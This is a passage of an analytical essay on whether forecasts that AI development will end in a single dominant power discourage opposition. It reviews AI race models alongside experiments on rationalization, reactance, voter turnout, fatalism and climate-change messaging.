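By the same arithmetic, people who want AI to unify gain little from one more unit of effort at *P* = 0.99, so they could relax. But even if some company is certain to win, it may still be undecided which one, so each competitor has a reason to try to be the winner.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The quantity *e*, which they call enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

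In the simplest version, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, and no team knows its own or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1, two teams and *e* = 0.5, both teams choose full safety. If *e* rises to 1, both choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent.

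A forecast that AI will unify can raise *e*. A company that expects several AI developers to survive can accept coming second, but one that expects the winner to take everything may see second place as ruin. Two teams with the same skills and technology could go from complete safety to an even chance of disaster if their beliefs about the prize changed. A team that expects a benign singleton and doesn't care who builds it has a low *e*, so the forecast would give it no such reason to hurry.

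Armstrong and his co-authors also concluded that the race is usually safer with fewer teams, and they recommended encouraging groups to merge. Someone who worries mainly about accidents may therefore welcome consolidation that an opponent of concentrated power would resist.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much the prize matters in a scenario with three AI labs. The labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of the AI. If arriving early did not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize, the race would take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent.

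In Gan's basic scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Halving the contest's sensitivity to a lead lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 per cent. People who expect the leader to take everything are in effect assuming a very high sensitivity. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, so each lab faces a problem like that of the 460 campaigners.

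Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the sensitivity to make the labs race at that speed. The results are therefore useful for comparing cases but do not predict what will happen. The importance of the prize also depends on which change Gan makes first. The prize accounts for 91 per cent of the risk that racing adds, compared with a common rule, if Gan first removes the contest, but only 39 per cent if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger that its own research creates.

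Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster does not slow competitors down when the winner takes everything. A disaster would hurt both competitors whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each compares deploying now with waiting. Tan calls the result a "fatalistic equilibrium" and proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause or sharing the prize with the loser.

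Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. If both states fear losing control of it enough, each is better off pausing whatever the other does. If their fear is more moderate, there can be two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence can also help.

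The two models differ partly because Tan assumes the rival is already speeding up, while Roussel and colleagues let each state respond to either choice. A forecast that one side must win encourages leaders to adopt Tan's assumption. If they do so when a joint pause is possible, they may start a race they thought had already begun.

Some writers therefore object to talk of a race as well as to racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, such as a temptation to cut corners. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that the idea of an arms race could bring one about, and that this matters more than whether the idea is accurate. One contributor, Verity Harding, thinks competition between nations over AI is inevitable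 but argues against calling it an arms race, because the label encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration.

These arguments are about what rhetoric might do, and the models assume that competitors calculate their best move. There is some evidence that real people respond to competition in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Finding out what actual developers and governments have done requires historical evidence.

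### What the model leaves out

The claim that near-certainty discourages prevention depends on the logistic curve, and nobody knows whether that curve fits AI. Suppose instead that each unit of effort removed 1 per cent of the remaining chance of unification, as a regulator might by blocking one in every hundred routes to a merger. A unit would then be worth *P* percentage points, or 0.99 points at *P* = 0.99, and people who were nearly certain of unification would have the most reason to resist. If each unit lowered the chance by a fixed number of percentage points, the forecast would not affect the value of effort until *P* reached zero.

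People can also give the same probability for different reasons. One person might put the chance of unification at 50 per cent because they think rival companies and governments are evenly matched. Another might give the same figure because they are unsure whether a law of nature makes unification unavoidable or impossible. Effort could achieve a great deal if the first person is right, but nothing if such a law settles the outcome either way.

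The model also treats preventing unification and shaping its terms as separate activities. In practice they can affect each other. A safety researcher who joins the leading company to influence its plans may help it pull further ahead, which raises *P*. A campaign for an independent court to supervise a future AI authority could lower *P* if it convinced governments that the authority would be too dangerous to create.

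The model also leaves out delay. Opponents who cannot prevent unification may still postpone it by ten years, which would benefit people who live through those years and might give others time to find a way to avoid it.

Finally, the model includes only the results of effort. Some people protest out of loyalty to friends or out of anger, and a forecast may not change those reasons. Others may respond to the word "inevitable" by resenting it or by persuading themselves that the outcome isn't so bad. In that case the value of preventing unification, which the model fixes at 100, would change along with *P*.

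## Experiments on outcomes presented as certain

The model left out two responses, which psychologists call rationalization and reactance. Rationalization means starting to mind an unwelcome outcome less because it seems likely, while reactance means resenting the outcome and placing more value on what one stands to lose. Experimenters have studied both, and have also tested whether people try less hard when a result looks settled. The experiments described here involved elections, speed limits and diseases, and none involved AI.

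### Coming to like a likely outcome

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each questionnaire opened with one of five forecasts from a supposed group of experts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

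Republicans rated Bush higher when he seemed likely to win, and did the same for Gore. Democrats liked Gore less as he became less likely to win. They also seemed to like Bush slightly more as he became more likely to win, but that change could have been due to chance. People who supported neither party did not change their ratings. But a forecast of vote shares also shows how popular each candidate is, so partisans may have been following popular opinion.

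A second experiment removed that problem. Kay and his co-authors told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Some students read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either very large or small. The more likely a large change seemed, the less students disliked a rise and the more they liked a cut. The odds made no difference to how they felt about small changes. Two other psychologists had earlier found no rationalization, and Kay and his co-authors suspected that this was because the pair had asked students about things they didn't care about, such as higher ticket prices for sports events.

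The students still preferred fee cuts to fee rises, so a high probability softened their opposition without turning it into support. In the model, even a modest softening can lead someone to stop resisting. Someone who works on prevention only if a unit of effort is worth more than 0.08 would still do so at *P* = 0.9, where a unit is worth 0.09. If the forecast also lowered the value they put on preventing unification from 100 to 80, a unit would be worth 0.072 and they would stop.

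The effect appeared only in people with a stake in the outcome. If it carries over to AI, a forecast of unification would do most to soften the views of the people who care most about it. But the highest odds in the tuition experiment were 80 per cent, and only about 17 students saw each version of the question. The experiment also measured what people liked, without asking them to do anything.

### Certain and nearly certain

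Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and react against it when it might not take effect. They told 76 undergraduates that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

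Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the first group did, and students who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably. Both effects came from students who drove often.

The second experiment tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. Compared with people who read about no ban, those who read that the ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, and those who read that officials might vote it down said it mattered more. It made no detectable difference whether the chance of a vote against the ban was described as "quite small" or "reasonable". To test whether people had simply taken the law's certainty as a sign that it was a good law, the researchers gave half the participants the same text about a ban in India, which had no such effects.

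On this evidence, telling people that AI will certainly unify might lead them to accept unification, while telling them that it will almost certainly unify might make them angrier about it. Careful forecasters rarely claim complete certainty, so their forecasts might provoke more resistance than slogans do. But listeners may not notice the difference, and Laurin and her co-authors point out that people can see an almost certain restriction as absolute, or an absolute one as open. They also doubt that people would rationalize something sudden and abhorrent, such as a decree that the state will arrange all marriages. Many opponents of a singleton would see its arrival as that kind of change.

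The results of the two sets of experiments are hard to reconcile. Students at Stanford minded a fee rise less when its odds were put at 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, whereas a very likely phone ban made drivers more attached to their phones. Part of the explanation may be that Kay and his co-authors did not include a control group that read no forecast. Mentioning the fee rise may have made all their students resent it more, with the resentment easing as the odds rose. People may also respond differently to losing money than to losing a freedom.

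Neither finding is secure. The speed-limit experiment had about 25 students per group, and the unfavourable reaction to the uncertain law fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kay co-wrote both papers, so a large replication by an independent team would be valuable.

### When the change arrives

Six years later, *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reported three field studies on whether people rationalize a change more once it has happened. The Association for Psychological Science describes the studies in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

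In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed the ban more favourably than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, Laurin surveyed smokers twice about how much of their smoking they did in various places, starting shortly before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers who took the second survey after the ban took effect reported a smaller share in those places than they had at first, while those who took it just before the ban gave the same answers as before. Laurin thought the smokers were playing down how much the ban affected them, although a few days of obeying it might also have influenced their memories.

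In her preregistered third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved after he took office, even among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The more real his presidency had come to feel, the more their attitudes seemed to improve.

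Everyone in these studies already expected the change, but its arrival affected them in a way that expecting it had not. A forecast that AI will unify in ten or twenty years should therefore produce less acceptance than unification itself would on the day it happened. Opposition may look strong in polls and then weaken just when a merger goes through. Laurin similarly concluded that polls about a planned policy overestimate how much opposition there will be once it is in force.

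Unification might also arrive in stages, such as a merger, then an exclusive government contract, then the closure of a rival. If people adjust to each stage, they may never face the whole change at once. This is a guess based on studies of a plastic water bottle ban, smoking restrictions and a presidential inauguration. Laurin also measured attitudes over a few days rather than years, and rationalization could fade over a longer period.

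### Whether voters stay at home

Someone can come to like an outcome a little more and still resist it. The model's main prediction is that effort is most worthwhile at even odds. Researchers can test this with election forecasts by changing how close a race looks while keeping everything else the same.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) began by testing how people understand election forecasts. It showed 4,151 Americans a made-up Senate race in which one candidate shared the reader's views. Some people saw the candidate's expected share of the vote and others saw the chance of winning, both based on the same polls. People who saw an expected share of 55 per cent thought the candidate would get 56.5 per cent on average, while those who saw the equivalent 87 per cent chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent, which would be a landslide.

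Participants did not fully believe the 87 per cent forecast, however, and on average put the candidate's chance of winning at about 70 per cent. If people discount forecasts about AI in the same way, an alarming one will discourage them less than the model implies. With the model's figures, a unit of effort is worth about 0.11 at *P* = 0.87 and 0.21 at *P* = 0.7.

Next, the researchers set up a game in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 people received $15 and played five rounds. In every round, the researchers put them on one of two teams and showed them random figures for the team's expected vote share and chance of winning. Players could then pay $1 to vote for their team, which they believed would improve its chances. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

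Players voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50 per cent. A 70 per cent chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90 per cent chance lowered it by 6.9 points. Likely losers and likely winners responded in much the same way, as the model's symmetrical formula predicts. The vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

The model fits the size of the fall much less well. Between *P* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.9, the value of a unit of effort in the model falls by 64 per cent. Voting cost $1 and could make a difference of $4, so a player who cared only about money would have voted only if the vote had more than a one in four chance of deciding the result, which would have ruled out voting except when the teams were almost level. In further experiments the researchers told players how large the groups were, from 4 people up to about 500, and this made no difference to how they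 voted. Players seem to have roughly judged whether their vote might matter, without calculating how much.

This suggests that a confident forecast would make a few opponents of unification drop out, while most would keep resisting. But no forecast in the game went above 90 per cent, and nobody had to give up more than a dollar at a time. A person deciding whether to spend years on a treaty campaign may think much harder about the odds.

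Evidence from real elections points the same way, though the size of the effect varies widely. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 per cent less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. Westwood and his co-authors also cite a study of French overseas territories, where voting after the release of exit polls lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. Exit polls gave those voters much firmer evidence of the result than any forecast does. Field experiments in the United States have had mixed results. Phone calls describing a race as close raised turnout among the people who answered, but postcards did not, and nobody knows how many people read them.

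Confident forecasts can also affect governments. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference in the 2016 election partly because it wrongly expected Hillary Clinton to win. James Comey, then director of the FBI, was also sure she would win, but he said this made him feel a duty to act, so he told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into her emails.

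### Feeling doomed

Economists have studied whether people who think they will inevitably catch an incurable disease stop protecting themselves. Such an infection is permanent, as unification might be, whereas voters who lose an election can try again a few years later.

Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, explains why that could be rational. If each exposure to a virus carries a risk *x*, the chance of infection after *n* exposures is

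1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

Suppose two people have each been exposed to a virus five times. One believes the risk of infection is 10 per cent each time, so they think they have a 41 per cent chance of already being infected, and a sixth exposure would add about 6 percentage points. The other believes the risk is 50 per cent, so they think they are 97 per cent likely to be infected already, and a sixth exposure would add less than 2 points. The second person has less reason to be careful, even though they think the virus is far more dangerous.

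Kerwin tested this in 2012 in 70 villages in southern Malawi, where many people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. In half the villages, interviewers told people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 per cent chance of catching the virus in a year. One to four months later, they asked 1,292 of the original 1,503 people about their sexual activity.

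On average, risky sex rose slightly, since sex now seemed less dangerous. But among the tenth of people whose initial estimates of the risk were highest, it fell by nearly half, and they also became more likely to report having an HIV test. Learning that they were probably not doomed seems to have given them a reason to be careful again.

For AI, the model suggests that evidence against inevitability could bring a small group of fatalists back to campaigning while making other people slightly complacent. The comparison is imperfect, because Kerwin's fatalists thought they might already have the virus, and nobody thinks AI has already unified. But someone could believe that one company already has a lead too large to close.

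The Malawi result also depends on a small part of the sample and on self-reported sexual behavior. Kerwin (2020) registered the trial eight years after running it, so the registration is not evidence that he planned the analysis in advance.

Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic found something similar, though less clearly. Kerwin describes a survey experiment by Akesson and co-authors (2022) in which people who came to see the virus as more contagious became less willing to practise social distancing. That fits the idea that people give up when infection looks unavoidable. But Kerwin's theory predicts this reversal only among people who already thought the risk was high, and the experimenters did not find that pattern. They also measured what people said they would do, while Kerwin asked what people had done.

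In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the psychologists Hayes and Clerk (2021) tested the effect of calling a threat "unstoppable" more directly. They recruited Americans online on 27 March 2020 and analysed answers from 851 of them. One group read an essay that called the virus unstoppable and argued for letting it run its course, another read an essay arguing that distancing worked, and a third read nothing. The researchers then measured fatalism with statements such as "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading" and asked people whether they meant to keep their distance and stay at home.

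The fatalistic essay made people slightly more fatalistic but did not change their support for distancing. The optimistic essay made them slightly less fatalistic and slightly more supportive of distancing. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Across the whole sample, fatalism and support for distancing had a very strong negative correlation (−0.78). This does not by itself show that fatalism reduced support for distancing. The two scales partly measured the same thing, since the fatalism scale also covered whether staying at home makes a difference. People who disliked lockdowns may also have adopted fatalism as a justification.

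The fatalistic essay may have had two effects that cancelled out. Its frightening opening paragraph about the death toll could have made people more cautious, while its later argument that caution was hopeless could have made them less so. The group that read nothing saw neither part, so comparing the two groups cannot separate these effects. Speeches about AI that combine alarm with claims of inevitability could work in the same way, and only an experiment that tested the two separately could show how much each contributes.

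### Acting together

Most items on the COVID-19 fatalism scale concern a person's own actions, as in "I can help to stop the spread of covid-19". They don't measure collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed by acting together. The nurse in Lisbon could reasonably think that she has no influence over AI and still believe that a coalition of governments could prevent unification. She might then vote for a party that promised to join one. A forecast that convinced her no coalition could succeed would also remove her reason to vote for that party.

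The optimistic essay appealed to both kinds of efficacy. It cited China and South Korea as evidence that distancing worked and praised the togetherness of a shared effort. Hayes and Clerk's experiment therefore cannot show whether people responded to the evidence of success, the sense of solidarity or the cheerful tone.

Soon after the uprisings in the Middle East began in 2011, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons speculated that citizens rationalize a regime's decisions while it seems permanent. Seeing similar regimes fall makes their own look less absolute, and they may become angry enough to revolt. The researchers noted that established theories of collective action also emphasise whether people can imagine an alternative to the present order. Their own experiments were about speed limits and phones, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, a court that blocked one large AI merger might do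 more to strengthen opposition to unification than arguments that unification is unlikely.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost also thought rationalization must have limits, since people do sometimes rebel. They cited Marx and Engels's idea that the poor would rise up once they saw they had "nothing to lose but their chains", and suggested studying whether severe deprivation stops people from rationalizing. Students facing higher fees still have much to lose, so experiments on them don't test this.

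The experiments gave participants no way to rebel. They could only pay a dollar to vote, promise to stay at home or circle a number on a scale. Somebody with what Plekhanov called "the vigour of despair" might turn from voting and petitions to a hunger strike or sabotage, but the researchers running the voting game would have recorded that person as having given up.

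## Climate experiments on messages of doom and hope

Climate campaigners disagree about whether frightening people makes them act or give up, and the same question applies to forecasts that AI will unify. Researchers have tested frightening and hopeful climate messages on tens of thousands of people. Some of these experiments measured real work as well as opinions, so they come closer to measuring effort than the studies of speed limits and tuition fees.

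The results depend partly on what the researchers measured. People can change an attitude, such as support for a carbon tax, without doing anything. Sharing a post takes a few seconds and may cause some embarrassment. Other acts take time, money or hard work, and these are the closest the experiments come to drafting a treaty or organising a strike.

The results also depend on whether a message changes beliefs about severity (how bad an outcome would be), certainty (how likely it is) or remaining control (how much people can still do about it). In the worked model, these are the value of preventing unification, *P* and *b*, respectively. Greater severity makes effort more worthwhile, while near-certainty or a loss of control makes it less worthwhile.

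People who talk about doom often claim both that "it will be far worse than you think" and that "it is too late." The first claim is about severity and the second is about control, so an experiment could show that doom motivates or discourages people without showing how believing the outcome is inevitable affects them.

### A test in 63 countries

The largest of these experiments ran from 2022 to 2023. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or writing exercises proposed by behavioural scientists, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

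One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message. People rated how hopeful, anxious or helpless they felt about climate change, read an illustrated text about its consequences, and rated their feelings again. The text warned that anyone worrying mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The passage the researchers quote describes how bad climate change could be and how quickly it is happening, but does not say that the terrors are certain or discuss whether people can still prevent them.

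The effects on attitudes were small. The researchers measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100. Belief rose most, by 2.3 points, when people described how climate change would affect their own community. Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points, when people wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. The doom message did not lower policy support on average, but it seemed to lower it among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate.

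Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed 51,224 of the participants by their politics. The doom message reduced policy support among people on the conservative side of their country's median, and its effect on them was 1.7 points worse than its effect on liberals. This difference is tiny, but it may matter for AI. Participants rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average, and few people are likely to be that sure that AI will unify. People told that it will may respond more like the doubtful participants than like the average one.

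Sharing increased much more. The researchers asked people whether they would share a post saying that giving up meat and dairy at two of three daily meals could cut food-related emissions by 60 per cent. The doom message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1 per cent, the largest effect of the 11, and it did so even among people who doubted climate change. Frightened people may have welcomed something easy to pass on, and the post called the change of diet "an easy way" to fight climate change.

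To measure whether people would make an effort for the climate, the researchers gave participants a tedious task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one real tree, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time. On average they completed 5.2 pages. None of the 11 messages and exercises increased that number, and the doom message was one of four that seemed to reduce it. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found the reduction among both liberals and conservatives.

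If the experimenters had measured only sharing, doom messages would have looked like the best way to mobilise people. Attitudes would also have been a poor guide to action. In the control group, conservatives believed less in climate change than liberals and supported climate policies less, but they planted just as many trees.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect Americans in the experiment. Neither group could accurately predict the effect on tree planting. People who confidently say that talk of AI doom must rouse or paralyse the public are making the same kind of prediction.

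### Hopelessness or lack of time

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggested that dwelling on the consequences of climate change might have made planting a few trees seem futile. They also suggested that participants, who had set aside 15 minutes for the survey, may have run out of patience. The tree task always came last, and the four messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete.

When the researchers adjusted for time spent on each message, five messages seemed to increase planting, but the doom message was not among them. Some of the reductions remained. This adjustment is less reliable than the original comparison because the researchers did not randomly assign reading time, and slow readers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

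In a second task, resting and working took equally long, so nobody could save time by giving up. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave it to participants from six of the countries after they had finished the first experiment. In each of 24 rounds, people could rest for ten seconds and earn 3 credits for a charity, or spend the ten seconds clicking boxes and earn up to 20. The clicking required between 50 and 95 per cent of a person's top speed. In half the rounds the credits went to a charity that cut carbon emissions, and in the other half to one that provided food.

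The control group worked more often for the food charity than for the climate charity. The doom message removed this preference, increasing work for the climate charity by about 3 percentage points relative to work for the food charity.

This result is weaker evidence for doom messages than it first appears. The figure compares effort for the climate with effort for a food charity, so it would also rise if people worked less for the food charity and no harder for the climate. An alarming message about AI could similarly attract volunteers who would otherwise have campaigned about something else. The doom message also had no detectable effect on a second measure, which estimated each person's motivation from a mathematical model of their choices. And since Cutler and colleagues tested 11 messages separately, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, one borderline success could easily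 be luck.

Cutler and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, mostly for missing more than a fifth of the rounds. If doom messages made some readers lose interest altogether, this rule would have removed them. The researchers thought their stricter attention checks might help explain why they found gains where the tree task had shown losses.

Together, the two tasks do not show that messages of doom make people either give up or work harder. Both lasted only minutes, and neither required people to cooperate. A campaign against a merger of AI developers could take years, and fear may fade or turn into exhaustion long before it ends.

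### Doom as manipulation

People may also resist a frightening message because they think someone is trying to manipulate them. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, tested psychological inoculation as a way to make readers more alert to manipulation. In this method, researchers warn people about a manipulative technique and show them mild examples before they encounter it in real messages.

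The researchers randomly assigned 521 British adults to watch either a video about emotional manipulation in headlines or an unrelated video about drawing. One example in the first video was replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed with four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four headlines on other subjects, and rated how manipulative the climate headlines were from 1 to 7.

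The control group already rated the doom headlines as more manipulative than the ordinary ones, by 4.40 to 3.31. The gap was much wider in the inoculated group, at 5.34 to 3.33. The video improved how well people told the two kinds apart by 0.68 of a standard deviation, which is large for such a short video. The improvement came entirely from greater suspicion of the doom headlines, since ratings of the ordinary ones hardly changed. Inoculated people also disliked and flagged more of the doom headlines and shared fewer of them.

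In the control group, people who found the doom headlines more manipulative also had weaker intentions to cut their own emissions. Each extra point of perceived manipulation was associated with intentions 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues took this as a reason to reconsider using doom to mobilise people.

That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. Every participant saw the doom headlines, so the experiment cannot show how those headlines affect intentions. The researchers randomly assigned the video but not how manipulative people found the headlines. Right-leaning participants saw more manipulation in climate headlines of both kinds, and they may have had weaker intentions to begin with.

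The experiment also gives some evidence that suspicion does not weaken intentions. The inoculation video raised perceived manipulation of the doom headlines by 0.94 points. If each point reduced intentions by 0.13, the inoculated group's intentions should have been about 0.12 lower than the control group's, but they were slightly higher, at 3.32 against 3.28. The simplest explanation is that people with weak intentions are quicker to call climate headlines manipulative, though the video could have strengthened intentions in some other way that hid the loss.

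For AI, this means that teaching people to recognise exaggerated claims of inevitability might make them share fewer such claims without making them less willing to act, though it might not make them more willing either.

### Whether hope does better

Many communicators assume that a hopeful vision is the remedy for despair. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption as part of a study of 17 exercises with 7,624 American adults. Some participants imagined a bad future that could follow if people failed to deal with climate change, and others imagined a good future that could follow if people acted. They imagined it happening either to themselves or to a fictional character.

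Imagining themselves in the bad future raised people's intentions to act more than any other exercise did. These intentions covered private choices, such as eating vegan meals, and collective ones, such as volunteering. The exercise also made people angrier and more afraid. Imagining a fictional character in the bad future raised intentions too, but neither version of the good-future exercise had a detectable effect.

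The future in this exercise was severe but preventable, as in a conditional forecast. The exercise therefore supports the idea that conditional warnings create urgency, at least in what people say they will do. The experiment did not include anything like the tree task. Writing to a future child, which came a close second for intentions, had reduced tree planting in the 63-country experiment.

Sinclair and colleagues showed some participants figures on how much various actions reduce emissions, either in a quiz or as plain text. These participants gave higher ratings to the impact the actions would have if many people took them, but were no more likely to intend to take them. The bad future raised intentions without changing how effective people thought the actions were. Believing that a coalition could win may therefore not be enough to make someone join it.

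Evidence that other people have succeeded may be more useful than figures. One message in the 63-country experiment told people there was still "a window of opportunity" and described past successes, such as the recovery of the ozone layer and protests that led American governors to build charging networks for electric cars. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that it raised belief in climate change and support for climate policies among both liberals and conservatives. But it did not increase tree planting, and conservatives planted fewer trees after reading it.

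Planting trees alone at a computer may be the wrong test of a message about acting together. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) measured advocacy instead, in an experiment on 31,324 Americans. The researchers asked people to join campaign groups, support candidates who prioritised the climate, and write letters to their representatives in Congress, which the researchers delivered. Of all the evidence here, this is the closest to the kind of effort that AI governance would need.

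The most consistently effective of the 17 messages described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in passing the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that funded clean energy. It also told people that taking part would make them happier and help them make friends, and asked them to write about such experiences. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Because the message combined these elements, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from collective efficacy and how much from the promise of friendship. An AI campaign that copied only the success stories might get a smaller response.

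A message about keeping America's natural wonders pure also worked well, including among Republicans. It told people to fight pollution "before it is too late", which implies a deadline that they can still meet, whereas "it is too late" alone would imply that they should stop.

Hope can also direct people towards the wrong kind of action. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned which changes to their own lives would cut emissions most. They committed to more effective changes, but became less committed to collective action, such as voting and protesting. The researchers had given them no figures for the effect of collective action, and thought such figures might have reduced or reversed the fall. Similarly, a user who switches to a smaller AI company's chatbot to resist concentration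 might feel they had done their part, and be less likely to write to a legislator.

Moral arguments can also motivate people, and their effect may depend less on the odds of success. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* (2025), participants recorded their actions in an app for 56 days. Those who received moral arguments recorded civic and political actions at a rate 34 per cent higher than the control group. These actions ranged from looking up information to joining a campaign group, and the treated group recorded at least one on 18 days on average, compared with 16 in the control group. No participants heard a forecast of defeat, so the experiment does not show whether moral arguments would still work after one.

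### Telling people that their actions will not matter

*Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a message that, unlike those discussed so far, told people that they had lost control. One group of students at Nanjing University read that climate change was inherently intractable, meaning that individuals' actions could not solve it. The other group read a neutral description of global warming, acid rain and ozone loss. From a list of ten everyday acts, such as eating less meat, the students then marked the ones they thought would help the climate and rated how likely they were to do them.

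The students who had read that climate change was intractable scored almost a full point lower on a seven-point scale of intention to act. This difference of 0.73 standard deviations is far larger than the effects of doom messages in the 63-country experiment. The two groups rated the seriousness of the risk similarly, but they did so before reading anything, so this shows only that they started out alike. The text, however, was about control over climate change, not its severity.

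This striking result comes from the weakest study. It had only 181 participants, and Xiang and colleagues say they divided students evenly between the groups but don't say they did so at random. If they split the original 198 volunteers into two groups of 99, then 16 of the 17 who failed to return the questionnaire were in the control group. Those who dropped out may have cared less about the climate, which would make the remaining control group look more willing to act. One of the published figures is also impossible. The intractability scale runs from 4 to 16, and the group that read the discouraging text averaged 14.52, so the standard deviation could be no more than about 4, but the paper gives 5.58.

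The students' answers were also about their own influence, as in "my individual action would likely do little". The nurse in Lisbon could believe the same and still support a treaty. Xiang and colleagues thought that climate change was solvable if everyone took part, and suggested that a sense of collective efficacy might protect people from discouragement. They distinguished intractability, a belief about the problem, from helplessness, a belief about oneself. They cited work from 2017 by Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum that linked helplessness about the climate to saving less energy.

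None of these experiments compared people told that a disaster was certain with people told that the same disaster was only likely. The doom message made climate change seem worse, the success stories made collective action seem more effective, and the Nanjing text made individual action seem useless. To isolate the effect of inevitability, researchers would have to describe the same flood to everyone. They could tell one group that it was avoidable, a second that it was certain but that its depth depended on future emissions, and a third that nothing could change it. If only the third group gave up, the cause would be fatalism rather than the belief that a flood was coming.

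### Warming comes in degrees

The results of even a perfect climate experiment might not carry over to AI. People who are certain that warming will pass two degrees still have reason to cut emissions, because 2.3 degrees would do less damage than 3. A singleton either exists or does not, so people who are certain that one is coming can only try to delay it or improve its terms. The same degree of certainty should therefore discourage people more about unification than about warming.

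Some effects of warming are all or nothing, such as the extinction of a species, and AI companies could consolidate gradually, from ten to five to two, before any of them held decisive power. Opponents could make unification seem more like warming by describing it as a series of mergers, each of which regulators could block. People who thought the final outcome likely would then have a reason to oppose the next merger.

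A more basic difference is that nobody can win climate change. People who conclude that warming is certain have no rival to race against, and almost nobody wants it to happen. The climate experiments therefore cannot show whether people would switch from trying to prevent an outcome to trying to win. The closest equivalent would be switching from cutting emissions to building sea walls, which none of these experiments measured.

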